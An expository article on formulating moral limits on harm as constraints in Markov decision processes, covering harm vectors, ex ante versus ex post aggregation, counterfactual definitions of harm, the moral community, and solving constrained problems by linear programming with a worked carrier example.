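# Moral Limits on Harm as Constraints in a Markov Decision Process

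## Markov decision processes, harm and acceptability

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. The model dates from operations research in the 1950s. Ecologists, economists and health researchers use it, and it is the standard framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards. In the ordinary model, the agent aims only to collect as much reward as it can. If collecting the reward hurts somebody, the modeller has to decide how to handle the harm. One option is to leave the reward unchanged and add a limit on harm, so that the agent looks for the most rewarding behaviour that stays within the limit.

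Such limits come in many forms. The same agent can behave quite differently under a cap on average harm than under a cap on the harm to whoever fares worst.

### States, actions, policies and runs

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the finite version of the model has a set $S$ of states, which are the situations the agent may be in, and a set $A$ of actions. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. An initial distribution $p_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state, and the reward $r(s,a,s')$ is a number that the agent earns at each step. The model is called "Markov" because the transition probabilities depend on the present state and action but not on how the agent got there.

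In a simple example, a carrier moves dangerous cargo on two successive days. Each morning it picks one of three routes. Road 1 earns 10 and does 1 unit of harm to village 1. Road 2 earns 9 and does 1 unit of harm to village 2. A detour earns 4 and harms nobody. The states are "first morning", "second morning" and "finished", and the actions are the three routes. The transitions are certain because every route leads to the same next state.

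A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes, or with what probability, in each situation. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a policy may depend on everything the agent has observed so far, not just the current state, and it may randomise. The same text expresses reservations about randomising, because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which a hospital, for example, might struggle to explain to its doctors. The carrier could use both randomness and memory by tossing a coin to choose a road on the first morning and taking the same road again on the second.

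One complete course of events from start to finish is a run. (*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), like much of the literature, uses the word "trajectory".) Write $h_t = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t)$ for the states and actions up to step $t$. The probability that policy $\pi$ produces a particular run of $T$ steps is then

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_T) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

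The agent's policy determines the factors $\pi$, and its environment determines the factors $P$. For the carrier, every $P$ equals 1, so any randomness comes from the policy.

The total reward of a run is $R=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, and the usual aim is to maximize its expected value $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R]$. Many authors multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that later rewards count for less and an infinite sum stays finite. The carrier's problem lasts only two days, so its rewards are not discounted.

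To find the carrier's best policy for reward alone, work backwards. On the second morning the most it can still earn is $\max(10,9,4)=10$, whatever it did the day before. On the first morning it can therefore look forward to $\max(10+10,\;9+10,\;4+10)=20$. The general form of this step is the Bellman equation, which for an undiscounted problem with an end reads

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+V(s')\bigr],$$

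where $V(s)$ is the best expected reward still to come from state $s$. The unconstrained optimum is road 1 on both days. It earns 20, village 1 suffers 2 units of harm, and village 2 suffers none.

| Routes over the two days, in either order | Reward | Harm to village 1 | Harm to village 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1, road 1 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Road 1, road 2 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Road 2, road 2 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
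| Road 1, detour | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Road 2, detour | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Detour, detour | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Any policy the carrier might adopt amounts to choosing among these six rows with fixed probabilities. When only reward counts, neither randomizing nor memory helps, because any chance of choosing a row other than the first lowers the average reward.

### The harm vector

The two right-hand columns of the table keep the villages apart, and the general model does the same. A party is a person or group whose harm the modeller counts separately. If $c_i(s,a,s')$ is the harm that party $i$ suffers in a single step, its total over a run is

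$$H_i=\sum_t c_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

and the list $(H_1,\dots,H_n)$ is the harm vector of that run. For road 1 taken twice it is $(2,0)$.

This construction is not specific to ethics. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) also attaches a vector of costs to each step, for problems in which several costs matter and no single number captures them all. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) is closer to the moral case, with one reward function for each of $N$ stakeholders. Who belongs on the list of stakeholders is a moral question that the mathematics does not settle, and what counts as harm is a separate question. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021) use the philosophers' term "moral community" for those whose welfare an agent must take into account, and they argue that listing its members explicitly makes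 a developer less likely to forget one.

The harm vector is random, because a policy may lead to different runs. It helps to distinguish it from its expectation, because averaging loses information. If a policy harms the villages by $(2,0)$ half the time and by $(0,2)$ the other half, its expected harm vector is $(1,1)$, although no run produces $(1,1)$. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) makes the same distinction for rewards, defining the vector total of a run as a random variable and then taking its expectation as the value of the policy.

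Averaging loses information that listing each party's odds separately would not restore. Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, discuss two social policies for two people and two equally likely states of the world. Under the first policy, both people get an income of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Under the second policy, one person gets 1 and the other gets 0, and the state determines who gets which. Each person has an even chance of 0 or 1 under either policy, but they end up unequal only under the second. Capturing this difference requires the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each vector of everyone's outcomes.

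### The acceptability measure and the general problem

An acceptability measure is a function that turns the joint distribution of the harm vector under a policy into one number. Write $D_\pi$ for that distribution, $\Phi$ for the measure and $d$ for the threshold. The general problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi(D_\pi)\le d.$$

A policy that meets the condition is feasible. The agent may choose whichever feasible policy yields the most reward, and it gets no credit for avoiding more harm than the threshold requires.

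This is a special case of the scheme that Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein propose in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021). They define a moral principle as a function that labels every policy moral or immoral, and they seek the highest-value policy among the moral ones. Comparing a measure with a threshold is one way to produce the labels. One of their principles is based on prima facie duties, W. D. Ross's theory that we have several basic duties which can conflict. Neglecting a duty incurs a penalty, and a policy is moral if its expected total penalty stays within a tolerance. Another principle forbids certain states. It can also be expressed as a threshold on harm, at least for the states a policy actually reaches, if each entry into a forbidden state counts as one unit of harm and the threshold is zero. For computation, they rewrite the principles in terms of occupancy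 measures, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state, which makes it possible to use linear programming.

Engineers had already formalized a similar problem as a constrained Markov decision process, which adds cost functions to the ordinary model and requires the policy to keep each expected total cost within its own bound. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a standard process with an added constraint, and *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral behaviour in agents that act over many steps, uses the same formalism. Having several bounds requires no new theory, because requiring $\mathbb{E}[H_i]\le d_i$ for every $i$ is the same as requiring $\max_i(\mathbb{E}[H_i]-d_i)\le 0$. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that the expectation can be replaced with a risk measure such as conditional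 value at risk, which is the average harm in, say, the worst 5% of cases.

Because $\Phi$ depends only on the distribution of total harms, using this format means making the moral assumption that two policies with the same distribution are equally acceptable, regardless of what the agent intended or when the harm occurred. Anyone who thinks intention or timing matters has to include it in how harm is counted.

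A system may also have no policy that satisfies its moral principle. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable" and advise its developer to reconsider the model or the moral requirements. The carrier always has an acceptable policy as long as a harmless run scores zero and the threshold is not negative, because it can avoid harm by taking the detour twice.

### Combining over chance and combining over parties

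The joint distribution of harm is in effect a table with a row for each possible run, a column for each party and a harm in every cell. To reduce the table to one number, the modeller has to choose how to summarise harm across runs and how to combine it across parties. The summary across runs could be the mean, the probability that harm exceeds some level, or the harm in the worst run. Options for combining harm across parties include the sum, the largest harm to any one of them, and an index of inequality. The modeller can make either choice independently of the other, but the order in which the two operations are applied can generally change the result.

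Suppose the carrier tosses a fair coin on the first morning and, on both days, takes road 1 if it lands heads and road 2 if it lands tails.

| | Village 1 | Village 2 | Harm to the worse-off village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (probability ½) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tails (probability ½) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average over the coin | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Averaging each village's harm over the rows gives 1 unit for each village, so the larger expected harm is also 1. Taking the worse-off village's harm in each row and then averaging gives 2, because some village always gets both units. In symbols, $\max_i\mathbb{E}[H_i]=1$ while $\mathbb{E}[\max_i H_i]=2$.

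The second figure, $\mathbb{E}[\max_i H_i]$, is never smaller than the first, $\max_i\mathbb{E}[H_i]$. In every run the largest harm is at least as great as party $i$'s harm, so its expectation is at least $\mathbb{E}[H_i]$ for every $i$, including the party with the highest expected harm. The two figures are equal exactly when one party is among the worst off in every run that has positive probability. Since harms are not negative, the largest never exceeds their sum, so with $n$ parties the second figure is at most $n$ times the first. With two villages the ratio is therefore at most 2, and the coin toss attains this maximum.

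*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) derives the inequality for choosing where to put a public facility, where each person's cost is their distance from it. Its example uses the same numbers. Two people live 2 units apart, and a coin toss decides whose doorstep the facility is placed at. Each person's expected distance is 1 unit, but one of them always has to travel 2. In the paper, "ex ante" refers to the maximum expected cost and "ex post" to the expected maximum cost. Applied to harm, an ex ante limit restricts each party's prospects before chance has acted, while an ex post limit restricts how harm is distributed among the parties in the runs that actually occur.

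Four of the carrier's policies show how much the choice matters. Under the fourth, the carrier tosses a coin each morning to choose between the two roads, so $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ each occur with probability $1/4$ and $(1,1)$ with probability $1/2$.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected total harm | Largest expected harm to a village | Expected harm to the worse-off village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
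| Road 1 on both days | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One day on each road | 19 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One coin toss for both days | 19 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A fresh coin toss each day | 19 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

A limit on expected total harm treats all four rows alike. The lower three rows have the same expected harm vector, $(1,1)$, and the same expected reward, so no limit that depends only on that vector can distinguish them, and only the last column does.

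For plain totals the order makes no difference, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. *Assessing risky social situations* makes this point about utilitarianism. Hayashi and Lombardi (2016), in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, report a converse from earlier work, that utilitarian addition is the only method for which both orders always agree. That cannot be true of every conceivable rule, because the largest harm to any party in any run is also the same in either order, though a rule based only on that maximum ignores every other cell of the table. A limit sensitive to both averages and distribution will usually require choosing an order.

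In economics, Myerson (1981) named this problem the timing effect in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. In a passage that Gajdos and Maurin quote, he warns that a social welfare function may not settle a collective decision until one specifies whether to evaluate people's welfare "before or after the resolution of uncertainties". Researchers on sequential decisions with several objectives use different terms. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes the scalarisation of the expected return, where one averages first and then reduces the vector to a number, from the expectation of the scalarised return, where one does the reverse. It calls the former standard in the literature.

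Switching the order of the expectation and the minimum can reverse a choice. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, compares a sure well-being of 2 for both Alice and Bob with a coin toss that gives one of them 5 and the other 1. The coin toss is better by lowest expected well-being (3 against 2) but worse by expected lowest well-being (1 against 2). *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) favors the second approach because the first can count a policy as fair when it is unfair in every episode and evens out only across many.

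The preferred objective, expected welfare, is harder to compute, as the 2022 paper acknowledges, and it can also weaken what an agent can guarantee. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) considers an agent that must divide a fixed budget among $n$ recipients whose values it learns one at a time. If the agent averages over outcomes before applying the welfare function, and knows the probabilities, it can always secure at least half of what it could have achieved by knowing every value in advance. If it averages afterwards, and the welfare function gives enough weight to the worst off, the guarantee falls to $1/n$.

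An ex post measure of the kind in the table is still an average, so it does not require every outcome to be fair, as Barak and Talgam-Cohen note of theirs. A cap of 1.5 on the expected harm to the worse-off village would allow the policy that flips a fresh coin each day, although half the time that policy puts both units of harm on one village. Ruling out such runs requires replacing the mean over chance with the worst case, without changing how harm is combined across parties.

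A measure can also combine the two orders. *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* argues for taking inequality and uncertainty together, and one of the measures it considers averages the expected Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality, with the Gini index of expected incomes. For the villages, an equal-weight average of the last two columns of the table gives each of the four policies a different value: 2 for road 1 on both days, 1 for a day on each road, 1.5 for the single coin toss and 1.25 for the daily coin toss.

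## What counts as harm, and whose harm counts

In the carrier's table, village 1 suffers one unit of harm whenever a load goes down road 1. That figure measures how much worse off the village is than on a day when no cargo passes. A different baseline would give different figures for the same trips.

Suppose carriers have used road 1 every day for years, and the modeller treats that as the baseline. Each village's utility, a number for how well off it is, equals minus the number of loads that pass through it. Harm to a village is any shortfall from the utility it would have had under the baseline.

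| Routes over the two days | Reward | Harm vector, baseline "detour both days" | Harm vector, baseline "road 1 both days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1, road 1 | 20 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Road 1, road 2 | 19 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Road 2, road 2 | 18 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Detour, detour | 8 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If the limit is zero harm, the "detour" baseline forces the carrier to take the detour twice and earn 8, while the "road 1" baseline lets it keep using road 1 and earn 20. The limit then does not protect village 1, because the village has always put up with the traffic.

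### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a medical case to show how much judgments of harm depend on the baseline. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way 80% of patients survive, yet doctors prefer treatment 1.

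Working out who was harmed requires assumptions about individual patients. An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* assumes three independent traits. Half of patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies if they are resistant and not robust, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A patient on treatment 2 dies if they are allergic, which also has probability 0.2.

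The simplest baseline is the past. The philosopher Matthew Hanser has developed this view, on which people suffer harm when they lose some quantity of a good they had. Every death is then a harm, and both treatments harm 20% of patients. A program can compute such losses from what actually happened, but the measure cannot distinguish deaths the doctor caused from deaths the disease caused.

Richens and colleagues compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. They start from the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. To make this exact they name a default action $\bar a$. If action $a$ in context $x$ led to outcome $y$, the harm is

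$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\},$$

where $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the default action would have produced and $U$ is the utility of the person affected. In words, one goes through the outcomes that the default might have had, given what in fact happened, and averages the amounts by which the person would have been better off. Cases where they would have been worse off contribute zero here, and a matching formula adds them up as benefit.

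If the default is no treatment, and survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm of a treatment is the proportion of patients who die on it but would have lived without it. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0%, because patients it fails to cure fare as they would have untreated. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have lived untreated, so its expected harm is 10%. Both treatments raise survival by 30 percentage points, so expected utility doesn't distinguish them. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. For treatment 1, that is a benefit of 30 points minus a harm of 0, and for treatment 2, a benefit of 40 minus a harm of 10.

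Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, a paper they have since expanded, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that it is reasonable to expect. They had used the same device in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) to settle whether an action harms someone, and here they ask how much. Let $o$ be the actual outcome and $u_0$ the default utility. If doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$, the harm relative to that alternative is

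$$\max\bigl(0,\;\min(u_0,\,u(o'))-u(o)\bigr),$$

and the harm of $x$ is the largest such figure over all the alternatives. So harm is the distance from the actual outcome up to either the default or what the alternative would have given, whichever is lower. Their example is a restaurant tip. The customary tip is \$20, but Alice has only \$5 on her. If she leaves \$1, she harms the waiter by \$4, because she could not have given him more than \$5. With \$30 in her wallet, the same \$1 tip would harm him by \$19, and any tip of \$20 or more would not harm him at all.

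Whether an agent has harmed someone also depends on what "caused" means. On the ordinary test, an agent causes an outcome if it would have been different had the agent acted differently. This test fails when a thief robs Bob a moment before a second thief would have, because Bob would have lost his property anyway. Beckers and colleagues use a broader notion, actual causation, which allows some other facts to be held fixed while the action is changed. If one holds fixed that the second thief took nothing, Bob would have kept his property had the first thief not robbed him, so the first thief caused the loss.

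For the two treatments they set the default utility at being cured, because effective treatments exist. Of the 20% who die on treatment 1, four fifths are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have survived on it, so treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients and harms all of them, including the same 4%, because it kills them before the disease could. If one counted only patients whom another choice would have saved, treatment 2 would also harm 16%, so the 20% versus 16% difference comes entirely from the patients who would have died anyway.

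| Baseline | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's earlier state (loss of utility) | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Default action: no treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Default utility: being cured | at least 46% | 16% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object to the default action mainly because of the zero under "No treatment". If no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody counts as doing no harm, even though half the patients die. Their own measure puts the harm at 46%, because one treatment or the other would have saved all but 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of the half who die.

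The objection is serious for anyone who wants to use harm as a limit. If treatment 1 is unavailable and a policy's harm, measured against no treatment, must not exceed 5%, the doctor may give treatment 2 to only half of the patients, and survival falls from 80% to 65%.

Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and does not have to be inaction. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1 and the doctor does nothing, the sensible default is treatment 1, and the doctor's inaction harms 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of patients. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the default is to do nothing, so a passer-by who does nothing harms nobody. This is a fair answer, but choosing the default then requires a moral judgement that the definition does not supply.

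Choosing a default utility requires the same kind of judgement. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a medicine keeps a patient stable at utility 0.5, while surgery would restore full health, at utility 1, but has a small probability $p$ of killing the patient. If the default is 1, the medicine does 0.5 units of harm and surgery does an expected $p$ units, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has grown used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and surgery does an expected $0.5p$ units.

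Actual causation also gives awkward verdicts about harm in some cases. An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* describes an officer who sees a soldier drowning while two enemy sharpshooters look on. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if he does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot. The officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

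Each of the three measures has at least one counterexample, and a threshold means little until the modeller says which measure it applies to. A limit of 15% allows both treatments if harm is measured from no treatment, but rules out all three options, including doing nothing, if harm is measured from being cured.

### What transition probabilities leave open

The 10% and 16% figures depend on the three traits being independent. No record of deaths and recoveries could confirm that they are, because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial might show that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive on treatment 2. These results are consistent with the treatment harming nobody, if everyone who dies on it would have died anyway, and with it harming 20% of patients, if those who die would all have recovered without it.

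A Markov decision process has the same gap. Its transition probabilities do not link what happens to a person under one action to what would have happened to that person under another. Making the link takes a structural causal model, in which the next state is a fixed function of the state, the action and a hidden random factor:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,u_t).$$

To find out what would have happened under a different action, one infers the possible values of $u_t$ from what happened, then changes the action while holding $u_t$ fixed.

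Many such models produce the same transition probabilities but give different counterfactual probabilities, as Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) explain in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. Without further assumptions, a counterfactual probability can often take any value from 0 to 1. For example, when a patient has died on treatment 2, the survival rates alone do not narrow the probability that they would have lived untreated. The uncertainty also compounds from step to step.

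Lally and colleagues therefore add assumptions. They build on *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which derives exact bounds for a process with known transition probabilities, and extend the bounds to processes where the data give only an interval for each probability. One of the assumptions, counterfactual stability, is standard in this literature. Under it, a different action could have changed the outcome only if it made some other outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred.

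Stability decides the question in the treatment case. Patients are less likely to survive without treatment, so stability implies that anyone who died on treatment 2 would also have died without it, and that treatment 2 therefore harms nobody. This rules out the possibility that some allergic patients would have recovered without treatment. When there are only two possible outcomes, the same reasoning counts any action that makes the better one more likely as harmless. Stability may be a reasonable assumption for explaining a machine's failures, but it is a poor basis for a limit on harm.

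A designer also cannot avoid the problem by choosing a cleverer objective, such as one that gives a death on treatment 2 a worse score than a death on treatment 1. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if an objective scores only contexts, actions and outcomes, then after some change in how outcomes come about, an agent that maximises it will choose an action even though another is at least as good for the person and does less expected harm.

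When a causal model is available, accounting for harm may mean giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues used a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to randomised trial data, and measured harm against a dose of zero. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

Once the modeller has chosen a causal model, $h(a,x,y)$ depends only on the situation, the action and the result, so it can serve as the per-step harm $c_i(s,a,s')$ in the harm vector. But $h$ is an average, so it equals half a unit for a patient who died on treatment 2, although the actual harm was either zero or one. This doesn't affect a limit on expected harm, but a limit on the worst cases would be based on figures that understate how much harm varies.

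### A harm rate estimated from data

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bring the default action into a Markov decision process. At each step they compare the chosen action $a$ with a reference action $a'$. The harm rate in state $x$ is the proportion of people in that state whose outcome at that step is worse under $a$ than it would have been under $a'$:

$$\mathrm{HR}(x;a,a')=\Pr\bigl(Y_t(a)<Y_t(a')\mid X_t=x\bigr).$$

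"Moral Limits on Harm as Constraints in a Markov Decision Process" gives an example with four patients who each receive either surgery or medication at two successive steps. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient does worse than on medication. Switching to medication at the second step lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

The rate counts a slight setback the same as a disaster, so Li and colleagues also define a harm value, which measures the size of the loss. Both measures include only the outcome of the current step, so an operation that hurts this month and helps for years afterwards would count as a harm.

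To estimate the rate they need two main assumptions. The first is that there are no unmeasured confounders, meaning that no unrecorded factor influences both which treatment people get and how they fare. The second concerns how a person's outcomes under the two actions go together. Li and colleagues describe this with a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. Suppose both outcomes are normally distributed, with correlation $\rho$. Write $m$ for the average advantage of $a$ over $a'$ in state $x$, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for the standard deviations of the two outcomes. One person's advantage from $a$ then has mean $m$ and variance $s^2=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$, and the harm rate is the probability that this advantage falls below zero:

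$$\mathrm{HR}(x;a,a')=F(-m/s),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Data can supply the means and standard deviations but not $\rho$, which matters a great deal. If $a$ is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 24% for $\rho=0$, 16% for $\rho=0.5$ and zero for $\rho=1$. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

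Their algorithm subtracts $\beta$ times the estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome and then learns a policy in the usual way. In a simulation with linear dynamics, where the true harm is known, a policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 2.304 and average harm of 0.126. With $\beta=0.1$, the outcome fell by less than 2%, to 2.264, and harm fell to 0.070. Larger penalties gave a worse trade-off. At $\beta=0.5$, the outcome was 1.712 and harm was 0.043. At $\beta=0.9$, harm was the same but the outcome fell to 0.981, below the 1.548 expected from choosing at random.

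Li and colleagues also used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients followed monthly for 60 months, with four combinations of drugs, one of them the reference. The policies they learned had these estimated results:

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment as recorded | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Random choice | 3.360 | 0.339 |
| Learned, ignoring harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Learned with a harm penalty (nine settings of $\beta$ and $\rho$) | 4.901 to 5.701 | 0.065 to 0.130 |

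The penalty thus cut the harm rate by between half and three quarters and reduced the outcome by between 6% and 19%. These harm rates are estimates that depend on the copula, and nobody can check them against what the patients would have experienced on other drugs. Oddly, in the check on $\rho$, the policy that ignores harm has a harm rate of 0.268 at all three values, although the formula would normally make the rate change with $\rho$. The comparison between policies is probably more reliable than the harm rates.

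### The moral community

The moral community is the set of parties whose harm counts, so its size determines the length of the harm vector in a constrained problem. Beckers and colleagues also ask the modeller to name in advance any group that a policy must not harm disproportionately.

A harm limit can leave a party worse off than no limit would if the model omits that party. Suppose seasonal workers camp beside the carrier's detour, and each load that passes does them 3 units of harm, but the modeller has listed only the two villages. Without a limit, the carrier takes road 1 twice and the workers are safe. With a limit of zero harm, the carrier takes both loads past the camp. The harm vector is (0, 0), so the carrier has complied in full, but the workers suffer 6 units of harm to spare village 1 a harm of 2 units.

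No choice of acceptability measure would fix this. The measure $\Phi$ depends only on the harms to the listed parties, so it assigns the same number to two policies that cause the same harms to the villages, however differently they treat the workers. A guarantee about average harm, worst cases or fair shares among the villages does not limit the harm to workers at the camp.

A rule of conduct can leave parties out in the same way, even if nobody has drawn up a list. Nashed and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a duty to stay in its lane. The duty protects the passengers and other motorists but may leave out cyclists, pedestrians and construction workers. They call a system "inclusive" if it models every member of the moral community, "selective" if it models only some and "exclusive" if it has no explicit model of any.

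Designers may also be tempted to keep the list short, because each additional party increases the computation the moral constraints require. Nashed and colleagues mention a smaller community as one way to save computation, but warn that it may make the system perform worse. In their lane-merging experiments, they count only other vehicles, for simplicity, though they say a reasonable list for a road would also include cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers and emergency vehicles. They doubt that AI researchers can draw up such lists alone or crowdsource them, and recommend meeting the people a system will affect, with social scientists mediating if necessary.

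## Limiting expected total harm

Of all the acceptability measures, the easiest to compute adds up the harm to every party in a run and averages the total over runs. The limit is then

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{n}H_i\Bigr]\le d,$$

and the problem is a constrained Markov decision process with one cost, total harm. For the carrier, let $d=1$. Over the two days it may do one unit of harm on average, counting both villages together.

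Backward induction, or working backwards from the last day, fails here, though it solved the carrier's problem when only reward counted. On the second morning road 1 earns 6 more than the detour, but whether the carrier may take it depends on the harm it did the day before. If the carrier tossed a coin on the first day, it also depends on what the carrier would have done had the coin landed the other way, because the limit applies to the average harm across both outcomes. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) gives another reason why backward induction cannot be relied on, which is that the best policy under a limit may have to randomise.

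The usual remedy is linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum of variables while other weighted sums of those variables satisfy equations or stay within limits.

### From a policy to a linear program

The action probabilities that make up a policy are poor variables for this purpose. The chance of reaching a later state is a product of several of them, so expected reward is not a weighted sum. The occupancy measure works better. It records how many times, on average, the agent takes each action in each state:

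$$x(s,a)=\sum_{t}\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

If the carrier tosses a coin each morning to choose between road 1 and the detour, those two routes each have an occupancy of ½ every morning, and road 2 has an occupancy of 0.

Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. An agent can act in a state only if it started there or arrived there. Since the transition probabilities do not depend on history, the chance of arriving in $s'$ at step $t+1$ is

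$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s_{t+1}=s')=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

Adding this up over all steps, and adding the chance of starting in $s'$, gives a flow equation for each state in which the agent acts:

$$\sum_{a}x(s',a)=p_0(s')+\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

The left side is the expected number of times the agent acts in $s'$, and the right side is the expected number of times the agent enters it. The carrier has two of these equations. Its three occupancies for the first morning add up to 1, and the three for the second morning add up to the same total.

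Reward is now easy to write down. Let $\bar r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s,a,s')$ be the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent takes that action $x(s,a)$ times on average, so its expected total reward is the sum of $\bar r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ over all states and actions. Harm works the same way. If $\bar c(s,a)$ is the average harm that the action does to all parties together, the harm limit is one more linear inequality, and the whole problem becomes

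$$\begin{aligned}\max_{x\ge 0}\quad&\sum_{s,a}\bar r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\sum_{a}x(s',a)=p_0(s')+\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s',\\ &\sum_{s,a}\bar c(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le d.\end{aligned}$$

To turn a solution back into a policy, divide each occupancy by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}.$$

If the total is zero, the agent never reaches the state, and any action will do there. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that, for discounted problems, applying this formula to the occupancies of any policy gives a policy with the same occupancies. An agent that chooses actions using only its current state can therefore match the expected reward and expected harm of an agent that uses its full history.

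In a discounted problem, a factor $\gamma$ multiplies the arrivals term of the flow equation. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) also multiplies every occupancy by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to 1. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses separate occupancies for each time step. The carrier's program already has these because its states are mornings.

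### The carrier's best policies

Let $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ be the expected numbers of loads that go by road 1, road 2 and the detour. They add up to 2, so the expected reward is

$$10n_1+9n_2+4n_3=8+6n_1+5n_2.$$

The harm limit requires $n_1+n_2\le 1$. A unit of harm adds 6 to the reward on road 1 and 5 on road 2, so the carrier does best by setting $n_1=1$ and $n_2=0$, for an expected reward of 14. Any policy that on average sends one load down road 1 and the other by the detour achieves this.

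| Policy | Expected reward | Expected total harm | Harm to village 1 | Harm to village 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1 on one day, detour on the other | 14 | 1 | 1 for certain | 0 |
| One coin toss: road 1 twice or the detour twice | 14 | 1 | 0 or 2, equally likely | 0 |
| A fresh coin toss each day: road 1 or the detour | 14 | 1 | 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ | 0 |

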